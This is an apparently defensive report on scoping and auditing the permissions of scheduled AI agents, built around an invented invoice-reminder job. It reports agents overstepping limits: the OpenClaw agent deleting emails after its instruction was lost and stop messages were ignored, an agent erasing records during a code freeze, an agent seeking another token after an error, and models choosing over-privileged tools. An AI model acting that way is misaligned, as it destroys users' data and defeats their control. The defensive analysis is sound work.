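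The invoice job can therefore combine these choices by sending standard reminders with advance permission, queuing disputed or unusually large invoices for a person, and refusing every payment. An automated reviewer could check the rest for anything odd, but it shouldn't be able to widen the limits.

### A small risk, repeated

A job that seems safe once can be fairly risky over a year. If each run has a probability *p* of causing a harmful error, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one such error in *n* runs is

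1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A weekday job runs about 250 times a year. If each run has a 0.5% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error in a year is about 71% (1 − 0.995²⁵⁰).

| Runs | 0.5% risk per run | 0.1% risk per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 (weekly, day 8 to day 90) | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 23% | 5.1% |
| 250 (every working day for a year) | 71% | 22% |

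These error rates are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for an invoice agent. To keep the yearly risk of a weekday job below 5%, each run would need an error rate of about 0.02%, or one error in 4,900 runs.

An hourly job reaches 250 runs much sooner, in less than eleven days. An event-triggered job running at ChatGPT's limit of 30 runs an hour would reach 250 in less than nine hours.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one try. If a weekly run sends 20 reminders and each has a 0.5% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error is 9.5% per run and about 70% over 12 runs.

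Real errors often aren't independent. If the accounts contain a wrong address, every run may send to it. The chance of any error is then lower than the formula gives, but one mistake can repeat for months. The expected number of errors is *np* whether or not errors are independent, which is 1.25 for 250 runs at 0.5%. Checking the results after each run helps most with repeated errors, because finding the first one can reveal the rest.

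Testing beforehand can't establish that a risk is this small. OpenAI sensibly recommends trying a job by hand and reviewing the first few results, but five clean runs would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 45%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 clean runs, or about eleven years for a weekly job. People therefore also need to limit how much harm a single error can do.

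### Retries that send or pay twice

Suppose a user approves a £480 payment to a supplier. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost. The harness receives no confirmation and sends the request again. If the bank treats the second request as new, the supplier receives £960, twice what the user approved.

The approval should cover one payment, however many attempts it takes. As with restored sessions, a unique number on each request lets the service recognise a repeat. Scheduled jobs make the choice of number harder, because two runs can both try to do the same thing:

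| What the number identifies | Retry after a lost reply | Two runs at the same moment | Next legitimate reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt | Sends twice | Send twice | Sends |
| The run | Sends once | Send twice | Sends |
| The invoice | Sends once | Send once | Wrongly refuses |
| The invoice and the reminder's place in the series | Sends once | Send once | Sends |

With the last option, "invoice 1042, second reminder" has the same number whichever run produces it. The sending tool still needs a minimum gap between reminders. Otherwise, one run could record the second reminder and another could send the third an hour later.

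Runs overlap more easily when a job has several triggers. Claude Code lets users combine triggers, and each GitHub event starts a separate session. Its local tasks avoid some overlap by skipping a run if the previous one is still going.

Ordinary email services may not recognise such numbers. The restricted sending tool then has to keep its own record and needs a rule for when it's unclear whether an email went out. For a weekly reminder, the simplest rule is not to retry, because a customer who misses one can receive it next Monday. For a payment, the harness should check with the bank whether the payment has already been made, and refer the case to a person if the check doesn't settle it.

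The single-use number in UT Austin's design also prevents repeats, but it can leave a job stuck. The program marks the number as used before it acts, so if the program crashes in between, the approval is gone and the action may not have happened. Someone then has to check whether it did and, if not, approve it again. For a payment, this is usually better than paying twice.

### Missed runs that fire together

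If a computer is off for four weeks, a job scheduled for every Monday misses four runs. If the scheduler then replays each missed run, it could send a customer four reminders in one morning, all under the same standing permission.

When the computer wakes, Claude Code checks the past seven days for each local task and starts only one run, for the most recent time the task missed. A user with ten tasks could still get ten catch-up runs at about the same time. A job meant for nine in the morning may also run at eleven at night. The suggested remedy is to write a cut-off time into the prompt, but the model may not follow it, so a tool that sends customer emails should refuse to send them outside office hours.

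The invoice job doesn't need to catch up, because any invoice still unpaid will be there the following Monday. Catching up makes more sense for work that would otherwise be lost, such as a daily backup.

Approval queues can cause a similar burst. If a manager is away for three weeks, the agent may draft three reminders about the same invoice, and pressing "Approve all" on returning would send them all at once. Each new draft should replace the last one for that invoice, and old drafts should expire.

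### Jobs that never end and owners who leave

Many scheduled jobs have a start date but no end date. Claude Code's "/loop" command, which repeats a prompt within a session, has a time limit. A recurring loop runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. But the company directs people who need longer-lasting jobs to its cloud and desktop tasks, which don't expire automatically even though they have more time to drift from what the user approved.

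Products also stop jobs for reasons that don't depend on whether anyone still wants the work done. ChatGPT may pause an inactive task, Claude Code turns off a cloud task after 72 hours without the GitHub connection it needs, and Google pauses Gemini Spark's schedules if the subscription ends. A paused job keeps its settings, so someone who renews a subscription months later should review their old schedules before resuming them.

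A job can stop on a date, after a set number of runs, or when it reaches its goal. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can end when a condition is met, such as a parcel arriving. A job such as "Keep chasing late payers" has no natural end, so it needs a date or a run limit. Repeated failures should also stop a job, because they often mean something has changed.

Jobs can also create other jobs. In Codex, a skill (a saved set of instructions) can set up a recurring automation, and one of OpenAI's examples ends by setting one up. The limits on the first job should therefore cover whether it may schedule others, and any jobs it schedules should end no later than it does.

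If a scheduled job's owner leaves, the job may lose its access and fail, or it may keep running under their name. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's cloud tasks for the whole organisation, but that also stops every job people still need. Each job should therefore have a named deputy who can take it over.

ChatGPT's sharing feature suggests a good way to hand over a job. A shared link contains the instructions and schedule but no credentials, so the new owner creates a separate copy with their own connections and permissions. They can also check whether the job is still needed. But the original keeps running until someone stops it, so customers could receive reminders from both copies. The old job should be stopped before the new one starts.

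### A bounded version of the weekly invoice job

On day 8, the user could approve a job with these limits instead of simply choosing "weekly":

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Owner | The user, with a named deputy |
| Recipients | The billing contacts of 40 existing customers, taken from the accounts |
| Amounts | Invoices from £50 to £2,000 that are at least 30 days late and not disputed |
| Message | The standard reminder, with no attachments |
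| Frequency | One reminder per invoice every 14 days, and no more than three in total |
| Size of a run | Up to 15 reminders |
| Number of runs | 12 Mondays, in office hours, with no catch-up runs |
| End date | Day 85, even if some runs were missed |
| Everything else | Queue larger or disputed invoices, and refuse payments and changes to contact details |

If a run finds more than 15 eligible invoices, it should send nothing and alert the owner. Forty overdue invoices in one week are more likely to result from unrecorded recent payments than from every customer having stopped paying. Sending the first 15 reminders would annoy people who paid on time.

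The job can send at most 12 × 15 = 180 reminders. If each reminder has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 16%, and at 0.5% it is about 59%. The limits don't make a mistake unlikely, but the worst mistake possible in one email is a standard reminder to an existing customer who shouldn't have received it. The firm can apologise for that, but it may never recover a customer ledger the agent has emailed to a stranger.

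The sending tool has to enforce these limits and keep the counts where the agent can't change them. If the limits were only written in the prompt, the agent could ignore them. UT Austin gives the example of an agent on Replit, a coding platform, that erased live company records during a code freeze in July 2025. The user had told the agent more than once not to change anything, but its credentials still allowed the deletion.

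After the eleventh run, on day 78, the harness sends the owner a renewal request. The request lists how many reminders went out, which ones bounced or drew complaints, how many invoices customers then paid, and which connectors have changed. Renewal starts another 12 runs with a new end date, and the owner can narrow the limits first. If nobody answers, the job stops after day 85. If the owner had renewed it, the job would still be active on day 90, so the change in the staff directory should pause it until the deputy or a new owner takes over.

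The harness should also keep a record of each email, including the service's reply and the version of the limits that permitted the email. UT Austin calls such a record a receipt and recommends checking it against what happened, because the agent's own report isn't evidence.

### Permission to buy something while the user is away

Purchases raise the same problem in a stricter form, because the seller and the bank also need to know what the user agreed to. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as an open standard for this. It records permission in mandates, which are digitally signed statements that others can check. In the version published then, a purchase in the user's absence works roughly like this:

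1. The user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, for no more than £80 each. The agent restates the request, and the user signs an Intent Mandate with the conditions and an expiry time.
2. When the tickets go on sale, the seller prepares and signs a basket with the exact seats and price.
3. If the basket meets the conditions, the agent can approve it for the user by creating a Cart Mandate. A seller who isn't sure what the user wants can require them to come back and confirm.
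4. A Payment Mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and that the user was absent.

If the user is present, they sign the exact basket instead. The protocol therefore separates approval of one purchase from advance permission to choose a purchase within limits. A general "always allow" for a shopping tool would not record the price or the date.

An Intent Mandate can list permitted sellers and products and require that the purchase be refundable. It also contains a description in ordinary language, and any condition that appears only there has to be interpreted. An agent could cite "good seats" to justify almost any choice under £80. The signature proves what the user agreed to, which helps in a dispute, but not that the agent chose well.

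The mandate also needs protection against reuse. If two sellers each offer a matching pair of tickets, someone has to record that the first purchase used up the permission, or the agent could buy both pairs. A hijacked agent could pick the worst purchase that still meets the conditions, so the user should set a price limit they would accept even for that purchase.

Ortiz reports that OpenAI's Wallet completes purchases in ChatGPT with the user's approval. Asking the user to approve the final purchase avoids most of these difficulties, but the tickets may sell out before the user answers.

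## Limiting the tools, memories and helper agents that accumulate

Limits on each purchase or email don't control what an agent can do by combining its permissions. Suppose the user lets the invoice agent read files, so that it can find invoices, and separately lets it send email, so that it can write to customers. The agent can now send files out of the firm in two steps:

1. It opens the customer ledger. The harness finds a grant for reading files and allows the call.
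2. It pastes the ledger into an email to an outside address. The harness finds a grant for sending email and allows that call too.

The user approved reading and sending but never considered whether the ledger could leave the firm. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes more generally how calls that are each authorised can add up to permissions that no individual policy intended. This can happen without an attacker. For example, the agent might attach the ledger because a customer asked for "a full statement".

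*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which data may go into it or where that data may end up.

### Counting the routes out

If an agent can read from *r* places and send through *s* channels, it has *r* × *s* ways to read something and send it on. In the table below, the accounts connector only reads, while the others both read and send. A payment carries a reference the payee can see, a calendar invitation can go to an outsider, and a file store can share a link.

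| Connectors | Places to read | Channels to send | Read-and-send pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and email (day 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payments added (day 30) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Calendar added | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| File store added | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The user's five connections create 20 pairs of a connection that reads and one that sends. If *r* connections can read and *s* can send, a new connector that does both adds *r* + *s* + 1 pairs, so each such connector adds more than the last. All 20 pairs need review, although some are harmless and the job itself requires the accounts-to-email pair.

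Removing channels for sending quickly reduces the number of pairs. If email were the only channel, the same five connectors would give five pairs. On day 30 the user only wanted to see who had paid, so a read-only payments connector would have been enough.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

An agent can also escalate its permissions by combining permitted actions to cause an effect it had no permission to cause directly. For example, the restricted sending tool takes its addresses from the accounts, so an agent that may also edit the accounts can change a customer's address and then send the reminder there. Each step can be legitimate, as in the compositional drift described earlier. *AGATE* (2026) explains that whether the sequence does harm depends on the order of the steps, their inputs and what the user authorised.

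These sequences are hard to catch when they stretch over weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested for threats that build up across sessions.

One response is data-flow tracking, in which the harness records where data came from and who may receive it. Wei and Xiong trace the idea to security models of the 1970s, in which data kept its restrictions as it moved. In a simple version, every piece of data *x* has a set of permitted recipients, R(x). When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the result may go only to people who could receive both:

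R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose an invoice may go to staff and to the customer it names, but the ledger may go only to staff. The harness would let the agent send the customer a reminder based on the invoice alone, but block one that included lines from the ledger. ConLeash tracks sensitive files in a similar way.

Language models make this difficult, because the harness can't tell which parts of what the model read influenced a sentence it writes. Assuming that all of them did is safe, but it would prevent an agent that had searched the ledger for late payers from ever writing to a customer. The designer can avoid this by having a trusted program search the ledger and give the agent one invoice at a time.

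### When the agent picks a bigger tool than it needs

Each extra tool gives the model another way to do a job, and models often choose a more powerful tool than the job needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Any of the six tools provided for each task could complete it, but three had ordinary permissions and three had much wider ones. For example, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal HR form or by writing directly to the staff database.

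Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while they still had an ordinary one left to try. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Temporary errors in the ordinary tools caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but used one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also hit an error before it looked for another token.

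Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks with a note on each tool stating how powerful it was. Qwen3.5-397B improved most, with its rate of over-privileged tool selection falling from 38.4% to 19.1%. In most of the improved cases, though, the agent still turned to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once. When the researchers also told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, it finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

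Both studies made models unusually likely to choose the powerful tools, because those tools always worked while the ordinary ones failed on the first try. When nothing failed, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6–8% of tasks. Labels are worth adding because they take little effort, but removing a tool ensures that the model can't use it.

### What a helper agent receives

An agent can often start helper agents to do part of a job. The invoice agent might use one to read customers' replies and report which invoices are in dispute. The helper needs permission to read those replies and nothing else. But it is easier to build a harness that starts the helper with a copy of the main agent's whole environment, including its tokens, connectors and saved approvals. Several things then go wrong:

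- A customer's reply may contain malicious instructions, and the helper that reads it can now send email and use the payments connector.
- The "always allow" from day 3 applies to the helper too, although the user has never heard of it.
- Withdrawing the main agent's access in the harness may not stop a helper that holds its own copy of the token.
- The email service sees the same identity for both agents, so its log can't show which one acted.

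The rule that prevents this is that a delegate may receive only part of what the delegator holds. If *A* is the main agent's authority and *N* is what the helper's part of the job needs, the helper gets

H = A ∩ N

If the helper starts a helper of its own, the new helper can receive only part of *H*, so authority can never grow along the chain. This is one of the five theorems in Wei and Xiong's access-control model. They also note that permissions are easy to pass on but hard to narrow. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to each other, a signed card identifies the agent but doesn't limit the authority it receives.

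Narrow permissions for each helper don't limit what the helpers can do in total. In an example from Wei and Xiong, two agents that may each make one purchase can together make two. The invoice job allows 15 reminders per run, but if it divided the customers among three helpers and gave each the same limit, it could send 45. The sending tool has to keep one count for the whole job and reserve one of the 15 reminders before sending each email, so that two helpers can't both use the last one.

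Helpers can also pass data to each other. If one helper may only read the ledger and another may only send email, the first can include the ledger in its report and the second can email it. Messages between agents therefore have to carry the labels of the data they contain.

### Remembering who granted what

Once agents pass permissions to each other, a list of current permissions isn't enough to handle a revocation correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export. The organisation then revokes the permission of the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent got its permission only from the manager, but it may go ahead if the organisation had also given the agent permission directly. Before the revocation, the list of current permissions would look identical in both cases.

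The researchers prove how much such a list can leave out. Imagine *N* agents in a chain, starting with the organisation, in which each one grants permission to the next. An extra grant that skips ahead in the chain changes nothing today, because the agent at the end of it already has permission. But if someone later cuts the chain, that extra grant decides whether the agent keeps its access. There are N(N−1)/2 possible extra grants, and any combination of them may exist, so at least

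2^(N(N−1)/2)

different situations can look the same now and require different decisions later. For ten agents the exponent is 45, which means the record needs at least 45 more yes-or-no facts. That takes almost no storage, but the system has to keep the right facts.

Choi and colleagues then tested language models on pairs of cases in which the same question had opposite answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

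| What the model received | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| A short extract of events (four models) | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| The extract and a current decision from a trusted record (same models) | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| A short extract (GPT-5.6) | 0 of 32 |
| The full history (GPT-5.6) | 30 of 32 |

Because the two extracts in each pair were identical, GPT-5.6's score of zero doesn't reflect poor reasoning. The trusted record supplied the answer, so the near-perfect scores show only that the models could use the record.

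Another test is more relevant to agents that keep their own notes. Two models, Qwen and Gemma, updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) as grants changed, then answered from it. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right from its own memory and 94 from an exact record. Gemma got 61 and 88, respectively. The exact record always fitted within the same limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap.

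The researchers also compared two ways of handling the model's proposals. In each of two sets of 128 cases, Qwen proposed eight unauthorized actions. All eight took effect when the system carried out proposals without checking them, but none did when it checked each one against a trusted record, although Qwen's judgement was no better. The cases were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test what happens if the trusted record is out of date.

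### When a note in memory reads like permission

Many agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose the invoice agent suggests sending reminders after 14 days instead of 30, and the user never replies. If the agent saves "Reminders go out after 14 days", it can't tell in a later session that the user didn't agree. A note that reads "The user approved this" is even riskier, because it doesn't show who wrote it, what "this" covered or whether the approval has ended.

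In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for cases where an agent keeps a claim but loses the information about what the claim's source could authorise. Their benchmark has 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same claim came only from another source, such as a document or the agent's own suggestion. A later task required the agent to act on the claim if the user had made it, and forbade the action otherwise.

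The researchers tested seven methods of writing memories, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the agent saved at least one claim from a source other than the user as if the user had authorised it. In the remaining combination, it saved none of those claims. On average, though, the agent saved only 17.8% of the claims as if the user had authorised them. It saved 8.2% with their source and did not save the other 74%.

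The models could not reliably act correctly once a memory had lost its source. When the researchers gave them such memories directly, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the required one in 49.4%. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced them to 2.7%.

In a complete system that wrote its own labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the share of permitted tasks it completed stayed at about 40%. Zhan and colleagues chose the models for this system based on earlier tests, so other combinations may do worse. Labels also don't detect approvals that are out of date. On day 90, the note "The user approved weekly reminders" would still have the right source, but it would be a bad reason to send a reminder.

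Memory can also drift through ordinary use. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) examines how harmless-looking conversations gradually corrupt the files that OpenClaw loads in every session. *Always-On Agents* describes the effect as weakening the points at which an agent asks for confirmation, which silently widens what it will do.

Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 dealt with retrieving saved information, 72 with authority, and only 27 with rolling back bad state and its effects. The gap is probably real, because the researchers deliberately searched for more work on governance. But they describe the counts as estimates from a selected set of papers, not a census of the field.

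### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, ran an OpenClaw agent on a real inbox after it had worked well on a small test one. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to make room. Yue reported that the agent lost the instruction during compaction and started deleting emails in bulk (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

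A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while the agent carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted a huge part of the inbox.

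The cause isn't certain either. Yue attributes it to compaction, which fits what happened. But Windows Central also quotes Yue as saying that one "be proactive" instruction may have remained in the agent's files after Yue removed all the ones that could be found.

Under either explanation, the limit was only an instruction to the model. None of these accounts mentions an enforced rule, such as a harness setting that required approval for every deletion or a credential that could read mail but not delete it. With either one, an agent that lost the instruction could have proposed deletions but not carried them out. Yue's stop messages were also only instructions to the model. A stop control in the harness, reachable from the phone, would have ended the run whatever the model did.

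### Summaries that drop the user's limits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox case in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the limit. When the limit was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so giving the model an instruction it can read doesn't guarantee that it will follow it.

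Across a wider set of tasks, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of users' limits on average. Most of those tests used smaller models and conversations the researchers had stitched together. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks and found smaller but still serious losses. About one of a task's three rules against cheating was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth.

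Salle and colleagues also examined real users' sessions and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A likely reason is that a summary is meant to help the agent continue, and the agent can do that without an instruction like "don't delete anything yet".

Where the harness keeps a rule strongly affects whether models still follow it after compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same company rules in different places and then compacted the conversation. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's message, but didn't increase when they were in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which the harness left unchanged. Violations of company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders,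 increased far more than violations of general safety norms, which models often follow without a reminder.

Designers can reduce the loss of rules and limits when a conversation is summarized. Chen copied the rules back in after every summary, which brought violations to zero in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model read the user's messages and keep a separate list of limits, which preserved more than 90% of the limits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that limits disappear because the harness rewrites the conversation, not because it shortens it. A harness could therefore replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the user's words unchanged.

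None of these methods replaces a deny rule for anything hard to undo.

### A smaller invoice agent

The designer of the weekly reminder job could divide its access like this:

| Part of the job | What it gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | This week's overdue invoices, their payment status, and the restricted sending tool | The full ledger, the mailbox, or a way to make payments |
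| Helper that reads replies | Customers' replies about those invoices | Any way to send, or the main agent's saved approvals |
| Sending tool | The email credential, contact addresses and the job's limits | Free text or attachments |
| Memory | Notes on how the user likes summaries written | Anything that counts as permission |

The harness should choose connectors for each task instead of supplying every one the user has ever added. If the user connects payments on day 30 to answer one question, that connector should be available only in that conversation. If the user also wants it in the weekly job, the renewed prompt suggested earlier could also state what the combination allows: "This job could then include payment records in emails."

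The harness should remove tools that a job hasn't used after a few runs. An unused tool is a risk because the model may turn to it when an ordinary one fails. Some tools are there for rare cases, though, so the owner should see the list before the harness removes anything. An agent with fewer tools will sometimes have to stop and ask for one. That adds a prompt, but it lets the user see what the agent needs the tool for.

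The harness should keep permission records where neither the agent nor its helpers can edit them. Each record should state who granted the permission, what it covers, when it ends and which other grants it depends on. If a note in memory mentions an approval, the harness should check for a matching record and ignore the note if none exists. Old notes also need pruning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when facts had reversed, memories that only grew performed worse than no memory, while removing contradicted entries kept answers accurate.

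A reviewer can check most of this in an afternoon with test accounts:

1. Add a note to the agent's memory that reads "The user has approved all payments", then ask for a small payment. The approval prompt should still appear.
2. Tell the agent not to delete anything, force a compaction, and tell it to continue. The harness should still block any deletion or ask first.
3. Start a helper for a minor task and list the tools, tokens and saved approvals it can use. Anything the task doesn't need has come from the main agent's environment.
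4. Put a marked sentence in a confidential file and ask the agent to email a summary of the file to an outside test address. If the email arrives without a prompt, the harness is checking the reading and the sending separately.

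## Finding and revoking permissions that should have lapsed

A reviewer can test only the permissions they know about, and few products list them all in one place. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 production agent systems and found that 14 let users write policies, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, and 16 had settings for what the agent could reach. That averages more than two mechanisms per system, not counting the records that outside services keep.

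### Making the inventory

For the invoice agent, a reviewer would need to look in five places:

1. The harness's settings, for saved approvals that apply to the user, a project or the whole organisation, and for approvals inside old sessions.
2. The account page of each connected service, for tokens and API keys.
3. Schedulers, including the computer's own, and any token that lets another program start a run.
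4. The agent's configuration, for connectors, tools and helper agents.
5. Anything the agent has created that still works without it, such as a forwarding rule, a key or a shared link.

Comparing the first two lists is a quick way to find leftover permissions. If a service still lists a connection that the harness doesn't, someone probably clicked a "Disconnect" button that deleted only the harness's copy of the token.

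For each entry, the reviewer writes down who approved it, when, for what purpose, what it covers, and when the agent last used it. Knowing who owns the entry now and when it expires also helps the reviewer decide whether to revoke it.

The date of last use can be misleading because some harnesses may renew their tokens every day, even when the agent does no work. A service's page can then show yesterday's date for a connection nobody has needed for months. The reviewer should look instead for the last action that relied on the permission. Purpose is harder to determine because most saved rules don't record it. If nobody can explain what an entry is for, the reviewer should assume its purpose has ended.

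The reviewer can then decide what to do with each entry:

1. If nobody wants the work done any more, revoke the permission.
2. If someone does, but the permission covers more than the work needs, narrow it and have the current owner approve the narrower version.
3. If the scope is right but the approver has moved on, or there is no end date, ask the current owner to renew it with one.
4. Keep the rest.

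To stop a job completely, the reviewer should normally turn off the schedule first, then stop the helpers, delete the saved approvals and revoke the tokens. Tokens come last because an agent that loses its token in the middle of a job may look for another, as the one at PocketOS did after a credential error. If someone may have stolen a token, though, the reviewer should revoke it first and deal with the broken job afterwards.

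When reviews happen only at fixed intervals, a permission that should have lapsed stays usable until the next one. If reviews are 90 days apart and the permission is equally likely to become outdated at any time between them, it will stay usable for an average of 45 days too long, enough for six or seven more runs of a weekly task. A new connector or a change of owner should therefore also trigger a review.

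### What a log has to show

An ordinary activity log might record that the email service accepted a message on day 85 from a sender using the invoice agent's token. This proves that the token worked, but a thief with a copy of it could have produced the same record.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), a study of agents that pass reports to each other, makes a similar distinction. Authentication establishes who supplied a report, whereas a current grant permits particular actions. The study recommends that a service check the operation, the agent performing it and its inputs against the actual grant, whatever other agents claim about earlier approvals. The log should record the result of that check. For one of the invoice agent's reminders, it might contain:

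| What the log records | Entry for one reminder on day 85 |
|---|---|
| Action | Reminder about invoice 1042, the recipient's address and a hash of the text |
| Who acted | The weekly job's main agent, in run 12, under the user's account |
| Permission | Rule 3, first version: any use of the email tool |
| Approval behind it | The user, on day 3, when asked about a second reminder |
| State of the permission | Active, with no end date |
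| Decision | The rule matched at 09:00:04, so the harness didn't prompt |
| Outcome | The service accepted the message at 09:00:05 |

With these details, a reviewer can see that the harness followed its rules and that the rule came from a decision made 82 days earlier about a different reminder, which is a good reason to change the rule.

To establish whether an action was permitted at the time, the log needs the history of each grant as well as its current state. An action *a* at time *t* was permitted if the log contains a grant *g* for which

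start(g) ≤ t < end(g) and a ∈ scope(g, t)

Here end(g) is when the grant expired or someone revoked it, whichever came first, and scope(g, t) is what it covered at time *t*. If the new owner narrows rule 3 on day 91, the record for day 85 must still show the old, wider version. An approval added on day 91 also can't justify an email sent on day 85. The harness should add a new record for every change instead of overwriting the old one. If a deny rule or a company policy could have overridden the grant, the log must include their history too.

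The log should include refusals and unanswered prompts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that users be able to see what an agent did, when, under what authorisation, and whether the action needed separate confirmation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires a faithful record of authorisation events while the agent is running and afterwards for audit.

A one-time approval is easier to check than a standing one. In UT Austin's design, the approval contains a hash of the exact draft, so a reviewer can compare it with a hash of what the agent sent. A standing approval covers messages that didn't exist when the user gave it, so the reviewer needs the full text of the rule. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, includes a component for cryptographic proof of what the user agreed to. This proof could stop someone from rewriting the approval later, but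 it wouldn't show that the user understood what they approved.

The log needs the same protection from editing as the permission records. Storing hashes instead of whole emails reduces the personal data in the log, but the firm can't use a hash to show a customer what the agent wrote. It also needs to keep the messages for as long as someone might dispute them.

### How many organisations could produce such a log

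Many organisations probably couldn't find all the agent permissions that should have lapsed. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Asked generally, 84% said they could see how AI systems reached their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

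Illumio, a security company, sponsored the survey, which had respondents from ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio benefits if companies worry about uncontrolled agents. The answers also describe what respondents believed, and nobody inspected their logs. The gap between 84% and 49% is still informative because the same people answered both questions and were much less confident on the more specific one.

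Some of the 70% may have carefully reviewed a job and decided it no longer needed approval, while others may have stopped asking without ever making that decision. The survey can't distinguish between them, so the figure doesn't measure drift. More direct signs of trouble were less common: 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

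Other surveys give mixed results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and that 87% saw a gap in approval and control. But *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes a move towards caution in VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed, or planned to allow within a year, some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the surveys.

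Only a quarter of Illumio's respondents named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, fewer than named any other control. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". An inventory with end dates sets a specific day for tightening access.

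Lagonsin also reports that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent could save a reviewer time by compiling the inventory, and it could reasonably suspend permissions that nobody has used. It shouldn't renew or widen any, because a hijacked agent could then approve its own access.

### The invoice agent's audit on day 90

The audit below is invented, like the rest of the case. It includes the permissions from the earlier timeline and several it omitted. The colleague who took over the invoices confirms that the firm still wants weekly reminders. The finance manager approved the last two entries and still works at the firm.

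| Entry | Who approved it, when and why | What it covers | Last used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email token | User, day 1, to send one reminder | Reading and sending all mail | Day 85 | Narrow |
| 2. Accounts token | User, day 1, to read one invoice | Reading the full ledger | Day 85 | Narrow |
| 3. "Always allow" for the email tool | User, day 3, to send a second reminder | Any message to anyone | Day 85 | Narrow |
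| 4. Weekly schedule | User, day 8, to chase late payers | Every Monday, with no end date | Day 85 | Renew |
| 5. "Always allow" for looking up overdue invoices | User, day 8, to set up the weekly job | Overdue invoices and their payment status | Day 85 | Renew |
| 6. Folder access in an old session | User, day 12, to find a missing invoice | Reading, changing and deleting files | Day 12 | Revoke |
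| 7. API key for the accounts | User, day 20, to export one report | Reading and changing records, with no expiry | Day 20 | Revoke |
| 8. Payments token | User, day 30, to see who had paid | Reading and making payments | Day 30 | Revoke |
| 9. Helper with its own copy of the email token | Finance manager, day 40, for a review of disputes that ended on day 70 | Reading and sending all mail | Day 85 | Revoke |
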